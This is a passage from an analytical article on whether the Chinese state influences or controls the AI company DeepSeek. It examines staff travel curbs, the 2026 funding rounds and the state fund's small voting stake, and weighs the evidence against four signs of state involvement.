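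The reports about DeepSeek's staff and investors come closest to showing that officials intervened in DeepSeek itself. In March 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cited three people familiar with the company who said its executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that High-Flyer held their passports to protect information that might be trade or even state secrets.

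The Information had attributed the travel restrictions to company executives, but the Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* soon said the Chinese government had confiscated the passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities were responsible. DeepSeek had its own reasons to restrict travel, since competitors were trying to hire its engineers. But official pressure is also quite plausible, because the Wall Street Journal reported that same month that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against visiting the United States. Official pressure became more plausible in May 2026, when Bloomberg reported similar restrictions at other private AI firms, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel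 curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

The Information also reported, citing two people, that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. If they were right, a public body that held no shares in DeepSeek was deciding which investors the company could talk to. This had little effect on Liang in 2025, because he was not trying to raise money.

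## What changed when the state bought a stake in 2026?

In April 2026 Liang began looking for outside money, after High-Flyer's profits had paid for DeepSeek for nearly three years. Computing costs and competition for researchers had made that arrangement hard to sustain, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). DeepSeek then raised money twice in about six months, and state-backed investors took part both times. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder during the 2025 dispute over its independence, so these investments made the size and terms of the state's stake relevant to that dispute.

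### The first round

Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (The Information, 15 June) that the round had closed, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. Yicai's date of late May may refer to an earlier step. Investors had put in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang invested about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion, while JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture capital firm IDG Capital invested 3 billion each. The state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund reportedly contributed 1 billion, about 2 percent of the total.

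Most of the outside money went into a limited partnership, which then bought shares in DeepSeek. Liang owns 99 percent of the general partner, the company that makes the partnership's decisions. The other investors therefore have a claim on DeepSeek's profits but no say in how the partnership votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years. In return, TrendForce reported, they receive financial information and a preferential right to join later funding rounds.

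The state fund got different terms. It invested directly in DeepSeek, has voting rights and is not subject to the lock-up, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relayed an account from The Information that Reuters could not verify. A month later, on 15 July, STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news outlet, confirmed part of this when it found the fund listed in the company registry as a shareholder with about 0.28 percent, alongside the partnership with about 8.52 percent.

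Reports conflict less than they first appear to on whether the lock-up binds the fund. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) agrees with Reuters and TrendForce that the fund is exempt. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) mentions the fund's votes but not the exemption, which could leave readers thinking the lock-up binds it too. China AI Dispatch's *The Private Round* contradicts itself, saying that the fund "skips the lockup" but a few paragraphs later including it among the investors who accepted "no votes and a five-year lock". All these accounts go back to The Information, which reported that the fund is exempt. That is very probably right, but it depends on one newsroom's sources. The exemption may also matter less than it sounds, because the other investors' lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists its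 shares.

These terms differ a good deal from what Fortune reported in May. In *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, Lazarus (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment and that "The check came from the Chinese government." She named the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state chip fund known as the Big Fund, as the lead investor. The Financial Times had reported that month only that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the investment. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest backer instead. A different state fund had invested, contributing a twentieth as much as he did.

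### What a vote of 0.3 percent can do

The registry's figure of 0.28 percent for the state's stake fits the reported valuations of DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) put the company's value after the round at more than 350 billion yuan, citing a regulatory filing by Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. The state's 1 billion yuan is 0.29 percent of 350 billion, or 0.25 percent of the 400 billion valuation given by one of Jiang's sources.

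The fund's votes alone are too few to outvote Liang or block his decisions. Chinese law requires two-thirds of the votes for a limited company's most important decisions, such as changing its articles of association. In November, IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported an estimate that Liang still held 67.42 percent directly and indirectly, and he presumably also controls the votes of the investors' partnerships. But the fund can attend shareholders' meetings and ask to inspect DeepSeek's books, which is formal access that no public body is known to have had before.

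A small shareholding can matter far more if it is a golden share. Such shares can give the state influence over content and major investments, according to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate-ownership data. In January 2023, for example, a fund controlled by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Egypt Independent reported that a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator joined the board at the same time.

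No one has reported that the state has a board seat or a veto at DeepSeek. This is less reassuring than it would be for a listed company, because such rights would normally appear in the company's articles or in a private shareholder agreement, and neither is public. DeepSeek refiled its articles with the registry on 24 November, but IT Home did not report their contents. So far, the known stake resembles a golden share only in its size and the kind of investor that holds it.

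The terms of the state fund's investment may be more revealing than the size of its stake. Tencent paid ten times as much as the fund and got no vote. Liang may have wanted the fund's goodwill, or thought he could not refuse it, or the fund's own rules may have kept it out of a partnership run by a private individual. The last explanation has some support, since STAR Market Daily reported that some state investors stayed out of the second round because they would not join the partnership. But DeepSeek made an exception for the national fund and not for those investors, which suggests that the fund had special standing.

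### What Liang told his investors

Liang met the first-round investors in May, and a record of the meeting spread on Chinese websites in late July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* for National Business Daily, reported that the meeting lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes and that the full record runs to 34,000 characters. An institutional investor in DeepSeek told the newspaper that the record was genuine. DeepSeek did not reply to the newspaper's questions. Two days later, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the text and that DeepSeek had not commented.

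The leaked record is probably authentic. In June, a month before the leak, Jiang had already reported an online meeting in May at which Liang said DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent, a theme that recurs throughout the leaked text. The exact wording is less certain, since no recording or official transcript is public.

In August, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlighted Liang's remark that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if the company failed. ChinaTalk advised against reading this as a literal denial of state support, given how much power the Communist Party has over a small laboratory, and thought Liang was probably assuring his audience that he would be careful with their money. The remark also concerns only a rescue, not other kinds of state support or state control. Liang made it before state-owned companies had invested tens of billions of yuan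 in DeepSeek, and those companies would now lose a good deal if it failed.

ChinaTalk also judged that Liang "appears to have somewhat settled into the national-champion role". He spoke of a "historic mission" when describing how China would overcome its shortage of advanced chips, and said DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. ChinaTalk added that he did not want to be an openly proud part of "China, Inc." but saw value in agreeing with Beijing on technological self-reliance. This is a shift from 2025, when Sun described him as an unlikely poster child for nation-building. However, ChinaTalk's judgement is about his attitude and does not show that he received anything from the state.

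### The second round

The leak interrupted a second funding round that had begun weeks after the first. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek told some prospective backers they would not be signing as expected, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The talks resumed, and by late October DeepSeek had raised about 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, twice as much as in the first round. People familiar with the deal attributed the larger sum to the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fear of an AI bubble.

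The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions." Caiwen, a Chinese financial outlet that relayed the details, put the share of state money at about 27 percent, compared with 2 percent in the first round. Registry records published in November identify most of the institutions. The percentages in the table are from STAR Market Daily, which took them from those records. The sums are calculated from Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan, which bought 9.57 percent of the new investors' partnership.

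| State-backed investor | Share of the second partnership | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, telecommunications | 7.65% | 8 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities, a brokerage | 7.65% | 8 billion yuan |
| A fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5 billion yuan |
| China Telecom, telecommunications | 2.87% | 3 billion yuan |
| CICC, an investment bank, through two vehicles | 1.91% | 2 billion yuan |
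| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Reportedly invested separately | 1 billion yuan |

These sums add up to 27 billion yuan, a little under 26 percent of the round. The Information may have counted another investor as state-owned, perhaps the fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC.

The state-backed investors gained very little formal power. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the second round kept the structure of the first, so investors in the partnership again have no votes. The partnership owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, and the five state-backed groups in it own about a quarter of the partnership, so their combined interest in DeepSeek is about 4.3 percent.

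The national fund seems to have stayed outside the partnership again. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate shareholdings, rose by 3.471 million yuan in the second round. The partnership took 3.439 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remainder is about 0.16 percent of the company. At the 615.5 billion yuan valuation given in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), that is worth almost exactly the 1 billion yuan the fund reportedly invested. If the remainder is the fund's, it now holds about 0.4 percent in total, including its first stake, which the new shares diluted to 0.23 percent.

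Smith ended the February 2025 article by asking whether Liang could "deftly say no" if the state wanted a national champion. The second round partly answers that question. DeepSeek vetted its investors, and those who asked for better terms found almost no room to negotiate, according to STAR Market Daily's sources. The state investors who objected to the partnership did not get in. In 2025 the Zhejiang government had reportedly decided which investors could meet DeepSeek's leaders, but by late 2026 DeepSeek was turning away some state money. Provincial screening may have continued in private, but Liang clearly had a lot of influence over the terms.

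Liang had limited alternatives to state money. The United States had barred its investors from Chinese AI companies since January 2025. In April 2026, Lazarus reported, China's planning agency told three other companies, Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to get clearance before taking American capital. A company seeking 100 billion yuan within China will have trouble avoiding state-owned institutions altogether. Some of these institutions also had ordinary business reasons to invest. CITIC Securities, for example, is preparing DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market.

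### The four signs

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to apply the four signs of state involvement that Smith had proposed watching for.

| Sign | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Golden shares or a state representative on the board | Unknown | The national fund holds a small direct stake with reported votes; no board seat or veto is documented |
| Direct public funding | Documented | The registry lists the national fund as a shareholder; it reportedly paid 1 billion yuan in each round |
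| Preferential access to computing power or data | Not documented | Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, fewer than it sold to larger companies |
| Major government contracts | Unknown | Public bodies have used DeepSeek's free models; no large contract is documented |

Only the second sign is clearly present. The investor is probably the 60-billion-yuan state AI fund that Smith had mentioned as a possible source.

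If anything, the evidence on computing power suggests that the state has not favoured DeepSeek. Huawei is not a public body, but officials have an obvious interest in who gets its chips, so a favoured company might expect priority. Liang told investors that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 200,000 Huawei chips of the same generation. His reported allocation was 8 percent of that. He also said that DeepSeek had built all its own computing clusters, and TMTPost reported that it was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This could change, because TMTPost relayed reports in November that DeepSeek would train its next model on Huawei chips, and China Mobile and China Telecom might offer computing power as well as capital. ChinaTalk reported Liang's remark that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", but the remark does not identify who, if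 anyone, helps it to do so.

Government contracts are harder to judge, because public bodies can use DeepSeek's models without paying the company. ChinaTalk described many government offices connecting the models to their own systems after R1 appeared. The Information put the company's revenue at $70 million as of July, ten times as much as in 2025, so any state contracts up to then must have been worth less than $70 million, which is small beside the two funding rounds. A listing prospectus would probably settle much of this, since companies going public in China have to disclose subsidies and major customers. Yicai reported that DeepSeek planned to file at the end of 2026.

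### Were the critics of 2025 right?

The investments are not evidence that the state built DeepSeek. The national fund bought its shares three years after the company was founded and seventeen months after it released R1, so the fund's money did not pay for the models that made DeepSeek famous. The investments also add no support to Yam and Ha's claim that government ties could explain the company's rise.

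The first round does not look much like a hidden relationship coming into the open, though that is possible. A company with a secret state sponsor would hardly have needed its founder to supply two-fifths of the money, and the state fund came in as a small new shareholder. The fund's special terms do show that it had influence in 2026, but by then DeepSeek was a famous company that needed capital. Its position had been quite different eighteen months earlier.

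ChinaTalk's warnings have held up better because they were predictions. It suggested in early 2025 that political attention might bring state investors, and state investors later bought a stake. It is less clear whether the attention brought them. Lazarus cites PitchBook data showing that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018, so DeepSeek might well have attracted state money even if Liang had never met Li or Xi.

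In 2025, the best evidence for DeepSeek's independence was that private money had funded the company and no public body owned any of it. Neither has been true since the state bought a stake in the summer of 2026. "State-backed" is now accurate if it means that state institutions are among the company's investors. OpenAI's phrase "state-subsidized" still goes too far, because the documented money bought shares at the market price. "State-controlled" would require the fund to have rights that nobody has yet shown it has.
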